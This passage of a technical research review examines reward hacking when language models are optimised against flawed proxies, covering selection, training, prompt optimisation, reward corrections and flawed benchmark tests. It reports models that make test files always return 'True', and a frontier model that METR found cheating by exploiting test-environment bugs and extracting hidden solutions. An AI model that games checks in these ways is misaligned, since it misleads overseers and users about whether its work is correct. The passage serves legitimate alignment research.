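A collapse can happen even when the highest-scoring outputs are acceptable. *Multi-Reward Hacking* tests this on DeepCoder-RT, a set of 3,741 training and 185 held-out programming problems. Each problem has a large input on which the human reference solution takes at least 10 milliseconds. In one setting, a program earned half the reward for passing every test and half for finishing within 60 milliseconds. Some correct programs meet that limit, and only correct programs can earn the full reward.

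The table shows results on the held-out problems. A program is "correct and fast" if it passes every test and runs faster than the reference solution.

| Training reward | Pass@4, 1.7B model | Correct and fast, 1.7B model | Pass@4, 4B model | Correct and fast, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 17.6% | 5.9% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Correctness only | 32.5% | 10.3% | 59.3% | 16.4% |
| Correctness plus speed | 9.6% | 4.3% | 35.0% | 20.1% |
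| Speed rewarded only if correct | 35.5% | 9.9% | 59.5% | 21.5% |

When the reward was correctness plus speed, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@4 fell, but its rate of correct and fast programs rose from 11.3% to 20.1%. Training therefore raised the acceptable share if programs must be both correct and fast, but its effect is unclear if they only need to be correct. The single-attempt success rate must be at least a quarter of pass@4 and can't exceed it, so it was between 11% and 46% before training. Afterwards it was between 20% and 35%, with the lower bound set by the rate of correct and fast programs.

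The smaller model got worse on both measures. This is consistent with the rule that unlimited pressure leads to the highest-scoring outputs, because that rule assumes the optimiser can put probability on any output. A trained model can't reliably write a correct program for every problem it is given. Suppose that when it tries to solve a problem, it succeeds 40% of the time, half of those solutions are fast, and its failures are slow. Its average reward is then 0.30. A useless program that always finishes quickly gets 0.50, so training favours the useless program.

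Under the 3-millisecond limit described earlier, which no correct program could meet, training raised the share of programs that exit in time from 64.1% to 98.4% for the smaller model and from 29.7% to 91.4% for the larger one. After training, at most 1.6% of the smaller model's programs and 8.6% of the larger model's could therefore be correct. Before training, at least 5.9% and 11.5% were correct, so the share of correct programs must have fallen for both models.

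*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing models towards unusual outputs that were scarce in the scorer's training data. That description fits the negative answers better than the early exits, which were already a common failure before training made them almost universal.

Giving the second reward less weight doesn't reliably prevent a takeover. In the mathematics experiments, reducing the weight on negative answers to 0.1 prevented it in the 4-billion-parameter model but only delayed it in the smaller one. One reason is that GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers receives 0.1 and the rest receive 0, that answer is about 2.6 standard deviations above average, the same as if it had received 1. Reducing the weight therefore has no effect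 on problems where every answer in the group is wrong.

The last row of the table shows the paper's remedy, which rewards speed only when a program is correct. This kept pass@4 at about the level of correctness-only training for both models, but its success depends on the correctness check being sound.

### Weights, selection and prompts

An optimiser can also change a model's outputs by revising the model's instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares this method with training and selection. It uses the five-output example described earlier, whose proxy is called A below, and adds a second proxy, B. The example does not involve a language model.

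| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The example represents training by exponential tilting with strength up to 20, and selection by best-of-n with n up to 4,096. It represents prompting by a more restricted form of tilting, which moves probability a limited distance along one fixed direction.

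The paper gives average rewards, but the share of acceptable outputs can also be calculated from its figures. If outputs worth at least 0.5 count as acceptable, the share starts at 46% and then changes as follows.

| Method | Proxy A: peak share | Proxy A: final share | Proxy B: final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting (training) | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Best-of-n (selection) | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Restricted tilting (prompts) | 67% | 59% | 8% |

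Under proxy A, tilting at strength 20 gives d 47% of the probability, e 33% and c 20%, so the final average true reward is close to d's 0.40 even though d has less than half of the probability. With much stronger tilting, e would have nearly all of the probability and the share of acceptable outputs would fall towards zero.

Restricted tilting looks safest under proxy A because its limit stops it before e dominates. Under proxy B, the same limit gives little protection because the overrated output is already common. The final figures also depend on where each method stops. Tilting would have kept a 73% share under proxy A if it had stopped at a strength of about 3.8.

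The example therefore doesn't show that changing prompts is safer than changing weights. The paper doesn't claim that real prompts behave like restricted tilting, and it notes that limiting a prompt's length doesn't limit its effect, because a single line can change a model's behaviour substantially. It also shows that distance is a poor guide to risk, since a small movement towards an overrated output can inflate the score more than a large movement away from it.

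The paper also cites a prompt-optimisation system in practical use. The proxy score was the rate at which a judge approved the system's explanations. One prompt revision raised it from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. Precision in identifying defects (presumably the share of reported defects that were real) did not change.

### Correcting the reward between runs

Developers who notice that a reward favours an irrelevant feature, such as length, often correct the reward and train again. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a length correction in *Reward Bias Substitution*, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a published reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They trained four models at each setting and kept the reward fixed within each run.

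Average response length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the largest penalty. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open-ended answers, fell from 56% to 41%. The models' average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not change. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

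TriviaQA accuracy equals the share of acceptable outputs if any correct answer is acceptable. The fall from 56% to 41% is a difference between models trained on different rewards. It shows that correcting one flaw in a reward can make the result worse, but not when during training the share fell.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler explanation is that the penalty removed words that helped the model reach or express a correct answer. Under the covariance rule for tilting, a length penalty initially raises the share of acceptable outputs only if they are shorter, on average, than the others. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and both could be partly right.

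They also prove that no score calculated only on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that replaces one bias with another. The trained model's distribution of responses depends on how likely the starting model is to write each response, which a fixed test set may not reveal. They found that none of 30 published papers on such corrections reported enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded without increasing another bias.

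Selection can reveal the same problem without retraining the language model. Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-n selection to test two published length corrections on five reward models. One correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but in one of the tests, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 3.6 percentage points.

### When the acceptance rate barely changes with score

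For best-of-n, the acceptance rate at each score, η(s), determines how selection changes the share of acceptable outputs. Training on the selected outputs can change the share in other ways. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using models they had first trained to misbehave, for example by exploiting flaws in tests or agreeing with users' wrong answers. They then applied consistency training, which is meant to make a model's answers agree with one another, usually by training it on answers it has itself written, scored or revised.

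They report the rate of misaligned outputs, so the acceptable share is one minus their figure. In many cases, another language model judged the outputs. Their η is also the reverse of the one used here, since it is the chance that an output with a given score is misaligned. In one test, this chance ranged only from 47% to 56% across scores, and in most others it also varied by less than 10 percentage points.

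Choosing outputs by such a score can change the rate of misaligned outputs by less than 10 points, no matter how many candidates there are. Yet one method chooses outputs by comparing answers generated in different ways, and training on those outputs reduced reward hacking by more than 20 points on average. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, two other methods reduced it by 22 and 17 points even with only one candidate per prompt, when there was nothing to choose between.

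In principle, training a model on random samples of its own outputs should leave its distribution about the same. Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the change to differences between the training answers and the model's usual ones, such as the score that one method added to the start of each training answer. They also found that training on the model's most predictable answer reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, without any scoring.

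Selection may matter more for sycophancy, meaning agreement with users even when they are wrong. Training on the most predictable answers lowered it by only 0.7 points, but choosing answers by the model's own confidence raised it by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its drafts raised it by 7.8. But revision doesn't choose among candidates, so selection can't explain that larger rise.

Choosing training answers with a separate, fixed reward model also reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy. The same reward can therefore raise the share of acceptable outputs on one kind of task and lower it on another. A flat η is good evidence that selection alone will have little effect, but it doesn't show that training on the selected outputs is safe.

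### When cheating counts as success

Results for frontier models usually come from finished systems, so they don't show how the acceptable share changed during training. They can still show how much a result depends on which outputs count as acceptable. In June 2026, the AI evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent setup (METR, 2026). The technology news site The Decoder reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions.

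METR summarises a model's performance as a 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours. If cheating counts as success, the horizon is over 270 hours. R&D World reports that leaving out the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

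A 24-fold difference in time horizon can result from a much smaller proportional difference in the share of successful attempts. If the success rate fell by five percentage points each time task length doubled, counting cheating as success would produce the 24-fold difference by adding only about 23 points to that rate. The horizons alone therefore don't show how often the model cheated.

The result also doesn't show that optimising a fixed proxy caused the cheating. Showing this would require measuring the rates of cheating and honest success at several points in training, on the same tasks and with the same definition of cheating.

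## How far small-task results predict language models

Applying small-task results to language models could mean claiming that the same mechanism exists in both, that the share of acceptable outputs follows the same curve, or that the numerical values are the same. Strong evidence supports a shared mechanism. The evidence doesn't support one common curve, and most of the values that researchers have tested did not hold for language models.

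### The mechanism

In small tasks, the share of acceptable outputs falls when some unacceptable outputs score higher than acceptable ones and the optimiser reaches them. The same fall occurred in language models in the training runs with speed rewards and with a fixed code scorer.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a task in which a model must combine three or four integers to reach a target, and writes both a solution file and a test file. The proxy reward comes from running the model's own test, while the true reward checks the solution against the original problem. A model can earn the proxy reward by changing the numbers or by making the test always return "True". *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports that a model trained on this proxy soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test file instead.

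*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that accuracy on legal reasoning fell from 50% to 33% on 84 held-out examples between training steps 15 and 45, while the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088. On a larger set of 320 examples, 141 answers went from correct to wrong after training, and only four went from wrong to correct. If correct answers are the acceptable ones, training lowered the acceptable share of this larger set by 43 percentage points.

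### The shape of the curve

The shape of the reward curve varies between small tasks. With a weak scorer, average gold reward rose and then fell in the six-token language but levelled off in the ten-token one. With a stronger scorer, it kept rising. A rule about best-of-n may transfer better to language models than the shape of any one curve. Under this rule, the share of acceptable outputs changes direction no more often than η, the acceptance rate at each score.

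Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the same rule in *Whether or Where?* and apply it to public data with 32 answers per prompt. They combine 13 reward models with five sets of tasks, for 65 cases. Each answer is either right or wrong, so their curves show the acceptable share directly.

In 59 of the 65 cases, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were on MBPP+, a set of Python problems. Only one met the researchers' test for a rise followed by a fall: the share of correct answers peaked at two draws and was 5.9 points lower by 32 draws. In three others, the share began falling with the first extra draw and fell by 7.6 to 17.1 points in total.

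Selection therefore rarely did harm up to 32 draws, but this is weak evidence about stronger optimisation. If two proxies differ only in how they rank the top fraction δ of outputs, their acceptable shares under best-of-n differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n. If they differ only in the top 0.1%, that limit is 3 percentage points at 32 draws and 98 at 4,096. In the six-token language, the average peaked at about 512 draws, so an experiment that stopped at 32 would have missed the later fall.

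The curve can also change when the language model and its answers stay the same. Gui and colleagues collected 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with the reward model Tulu-3 8B. When the reward model received both question and answer, the share of acceptable answers peaked at 64 draws and showed no clear decline by 256. With only the answer, the share peaked at four draws and had fallen six points by 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat format didn't produce a clear fall, so the change of format may have been partly responsible for the drop.

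### Do the numbers carry over?

In Reddy and Karmakar's Gaussian model, a scorer with correlation ρ achieves a fraction ρ of what an exact check achieves. They tested whether this rule predicts Snd@N in other settings.

| Setting | Correlation, and so predicted fraction | Realised fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian simulation, N = 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ten-token language, weak scorer, N = 4,096 | about 0.50 | 0.32 |
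| Weak language-model judge on Python problems, N = 32 | about 0.12 | 0.74 |

The prediction was too high in the synthetic language and far too low for the language-model judge, so no single correction factor would fix both. The predicted order was more accurate than the predicted values. Across the 120 synthetic tasks, scorers with a higher correlation tended to have a higher Snd@4096 (rank correlation 0.59).

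A related formula failed even in the Gaussian simulation. It predicts that a scorer with correlation ρ needs N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match an exact check with N candidates. For ρ = 0.5 and N = 16, that is 65,536. For N between 4 and 16, the formula overestimated the number needed by a factor of 8 to 24, because it holds only when N is very large.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, had more success with a narrower prediction. They approximate the gain in average human rating under weak tilting as

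A·√KL + B·KL,

which has the same form as Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n. A measures how closely score and rating vary together, and B measures how the gain starts to bend as optimisation strengthens. Coefficients from one dataset predicted the gain on another better than assuming no gain. However, combining them with ratings from the new dataset cut the error from 0.0436 to 0.0259 when the prediction moved from summaries to translations. The main tests went only up to 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 already reaches 0.19 when there are no ties.

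Choi and colleagues also trained a language model with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. At an average KL divergence of about 0.04 nats, the gain was 0.021, about half the 0.042 that ideal tilting would give. A second reward model measured these gains, so they may not match human ratings. Still, the result suggests that gains from tilting do not always predict gains from training, even when the task and divergence are the same.

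### Predicting from ranks

Reddy and Karmakar's fix replaces ordinary correlation with a copula, which describes how the ranks of two quantities vary together, regardless of their values. A copula suits best-of-n, which uses only the ranks of the scores.

The prediction works as follows:

1. Estimate the rank correlation between score and gold reward from labelled candidates, and convert it to the parameter ρ_c of a Gaussian copula. For Spearman's rank correlation r without ties, ρ_c = 2·sin(πr/6).
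2. Simulate N pairs of standard normal values with correlation ρ_c, and keep the pair with the highest score value.
3. Convert the other value in that pair to a percentile, and look up the real gold reward at that percentile.
4. Average over many simulations, then divide by the average from selecting with the exact check.

Using the real gold rewards matters because they may already be high before any selection. If 75% of programs are fully correct and the rest get zero reward, a judge that picks at random has an Snd@32 of about 0.75, even though its correlation with gold reward is zero.

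The copula prediction had a median error of about four percentage points on the language-model judgments, far lower than the error from ordinary correlation. Its median error was about 14 points in the ten-token language, where it was not clearly better than ordinary correlation (p = 0.37). Reddy and Karmakar attribute the remaining error to mistakes that depend on particular features of the programs.

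The method does well on judge data, but it needs labelled outputs from the same problems, so it doesn't use a number measured on a small task to predict a language model's results. Comparing it with ordinary correlation also doesn't show how much of its accuracy comes from the rank correlation rather than from knowing the real gold rewards.

A Gaussian copula also can't predict a collapse. If ρ_c is positive, a higher score always makes a high gold reward more likely, so average gold reward never falls as N grows. An exploit that scores above every correct program breaks this pattern, but a rare one barely changes the rank correlation.

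*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also evaluates reward models on ranking, by how often they misorder pairs of typical outputs. This measure has the same weakness, because an exploit that makes up 0.1% of outputs appears in only about 0.2% of pairs.

At low pressure, this weakness may matter little. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where limiting n would help on held-out data. Using overall ranking accuracy, they ranked a case that needed a limit above one that didn't 97% of the time, compared with 98% using a measure of the top-scoring eighth of answers.

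### Checking selected outputs on real code

In the ten-token language, 300 labels on programs the scorer had picked were more useful than 3,000 labels on random programs. Reddy and Karmakar found no such advantage on human-written solutions to MBPP problems. Average Snd@N was 0.144 with 240 labels on selected programs and 0.170 with 720 labels on random ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Using 720 labels on selected programs gave 0.147, still no better than the same number on random ones.

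They tested two explanations. A very weak scorer might pick uninformative programs, but in the ten-token language the advantage existed even when the starting scorer had only 150 labels. Labels on selected programs might also cover too little of the output space, but a mixture of half selected and half random programs gave 0.148, so wider coverage didn't help.

The synthetic tasks and MBPP differed in how scorers were used, as well as in the kind of program. Each synthetic task had its own scorer, so every label gave direct information about the task where that scorer would be used. On MBPP, a single scorer was used on unseen problems. Running the synthetic experiment with one scorer for all tasks would show whether this difference explains the failure.

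Refitting on selected outputs still helped on real code. In a separate test, it raised the gold reward of the selected programs from 0.000 to 0.153 (p = 0.004). However, the tenfold saving in labels did not carry over from the small tasks.

### The case for small tasks

Small tasks let researchers get exact results, optimise the proxy almost without limit and change one cause at a time. In the six-token language, a computer can score all 55,986 programs and calculate the acceptable share for any n. With a language model, a researcher with 32 answers per problem can only guess what the 10,000th would be.

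A small task can also involve a real language model. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on access policies using one flawed check at a time, and scored every output with an exact check. Since they held the task and model constant, they could attribute differences in true reward to the flawed check. *Countdown-Code* points out that ordinary mathematics benchmarks are less useful for this because matching the known answer leaves almost no gap between proxy and intent.

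### The case against them

Researchers often choose small-task proxies because they expect them to fail. The van example omits the capacity limit on purpose, and Reddy and Karmakar chose a weak scorer for their training runs. Such experiments can show what causes a collapse, but estimating how often one happens requires a sample of proxies that people actually use, as in the 65 cases from Gui and colleagues.

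Small-task results may also mispredict language models because the base distributions differ. Many small-task experiments draw programs at random, whereas a language model mostly writes plausible ones, and this difference affects η. In the 10,000-program example, exploits make up 1% of outputs, and the share of acceptable outputs peaks at 71% with 25 draws. If exploits made up 0.01% and intended programs 9.99%, the share would peak at 99% with 66 draws. The best-of-n formula works for both distributions, but the peak for one doesn't predict the peak for the other. Training is harder to predict because it keeps changing the distribution.

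Small-task scorers are also shallow, and many only count tokens or short sequences. Stronger scorers did better in the ten-token language and among language-model judges, so a collapse with a shallow scorer may exaggerate the danger for language models. But even a very large scorer can do harm, since Nemotron-340B, with 340 billion parameters, was one of the reward models that made selection harmful on MBPP+.

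The hardest objection to answer is that many real intentions, such as driving safely and comfortably, can't be captured by any list. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose representing an intention by many separate requirements, each with its own measure of loss, set of situations and limit on acceptable loss. Developers train the system on some requirements and test whether it also meets the others.

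Part of the problem can be measured, but it takes a lot of data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua estimate how much worse a system does on new requirements than on its training requirements, based on the average squared amount by which it exceeds the limits. With their simplest method, estimating that gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples. They acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture the intention remains an open problem.

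The acceptable share can also be low even when outputs meet most requirements. If an output must meet 100 independent requirements and meets each one 99% of the time, only about 37% of outputs meet them all. When an intention has many requirements, small tasks can show how a known omission from the reward affects the share, but they can't identify requirements that someone forgot to include.

### Gold checks are proxies too

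Even when a task comes with tests, they may not match its intent. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from real projects, which engineers had already screened for faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138.

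In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed. It found flaws in 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 it didn't audit may contain more. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed those 82 because of their flaws would score 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

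Some models can pass flawed tests because they have seen the problems in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems judged almost impossible in the audit. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't, and linked it to a later release of the software. The measured share can therefore rise because a model remembers what the tests require.

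Tests can also accept wrong solutions. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which describes the audit, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found that tests that could let incomplete solutions pass were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, while human reviewers put the figure at 9.4%.

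Let FP be the fraction of wrong outputs that a check passes and FN the fraction of correct outputs that it rejects. The measured share is then

FP + (1 − FP − FN) × true share.

If the error rates stay constant and add up to less than 1, the measured share rises and falls with the true share, but by smaller amounts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) derives the same factor, 1 − FP − FN, for how much such errors weaken the training signal. Optimisation can change the error rates, though, and then even the direction can be wrong:

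| Situation | True share | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs passed | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 60% | 10% | 5% | 56% |
| Optimiser finds wrong outputs that pass | 50% | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| Optimiser finds correct outputs that fail | 75% | 40% | 5% | 46% |

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that language-model judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers reject correct ones. In the public data that Gui and colleagues used, all four falls were on programming problems, so some of the decline could come from correct programs that the tests reject.

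Errors that occur at random do much less damage during training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that a model's highest average test reward was 0.892 when both of the verifier's error rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%, at which point a verdict carries no information about correctness. The improvement over the 50% result was therefore about four fifths as large at 30% as at 5%, although most of these figures come from single training runs. Random errors favour no particular kind of wrong program, so the model has nothing to learn from them. An error rate measured before optimisation doesn't show whether the errors are random.

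### A study that would test transfer

A direct test would use one family of tasks, such as Countdown puzzles, for both the small-task calculations and the language model. Suppose an output contains three operations, with any bracketing, and may use any of four different numbers up to four times. Of the 81,920 possible expressions, 7,680 use each number exactly once. The intended set consists of the expressions among these 7,680 that equal the target, and a computer can find them all.

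The language model would write only an expression in a fixed format, without reasoning first. Researchers could then calculate the probability it gives to every expression, and from these the exact share of acceptable outputs before and after optimisation. A later version could allow reasoning, but researchers would then have to estimate these probabilities from samples.

The study should fix several proxies in advance:

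- whether the expression equals the target, ignoring repeated numbers
- how close the expression comes to the target
- a learned scorer fitted to labelled expressions
- a language-model judge
- the exact check with random errors, as a control.

Before testing the language model, the researchers would calculate best-of-n and tilting curves with all 81,920 expressions equally likely, and publish them as predictions. They would then apply best-of-n to the language model with the same proxies. The possible outputs, the intent and the scores would be the same in both cases, so any difference in the share of acceptable outputs at a given n would come from the base distribution.

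Next, they would train the model on each fixed proxy, with several runs per proxy, and save it whenever its KL divergence matched that of best-of-n for a chosen n. Without ties, best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 have divergences of 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 nats. Ties lower these values, so the researchers should calculate the divergence from the actual probabilities. They should also match it on each puzzle, because an average can hide large changes on a few puzzles.

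The divergence must be measured over whole outputs, not averaged per token. *Better Call Reward* logged a divergence of about 0.007 nats at step 45. If that figure covered whole outputs, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in the share of acceptable outputs to six points from its starting value. Accuracy had fallen by 17 points since step 15, so the figure may be an average per token. If the model writes reasoning as well as a final expression, the divergence between whole texts is at least as large as the divergence between final expressions, so comparing training and selection at equal whole-text divergence could make training look weaker.

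The main result should be the acceptable share, with Snd@N as a supplement. Reddy and Karmakar predict that Snd@N will fall by at least 0.10 between N = 2 and N = 256 on problems that a model solves 30% to 70% of the time. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and Snd@N falls from 0.85 to 0.75 over that range, the share of acceptable selections would still rise from 43% to 75%.

The mechanism carries over to language models if training on a flawed proxy lowers the share of acceptable outputs while training on the exact check raises it. The shape carries over if the curves change direction in the same order, and the numbers carry over if the shares agree within a margin set beforehand, such as five percentage points. If predictions that treat all expressions as equally likely fail but predictions from the model's own starting probabilities succeed, researchers would need to measure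 those probabilities for each new model. If predictions from the starting probabilities hold for selection but not for training, researchers would need a better model of how training moves probability between outputs.
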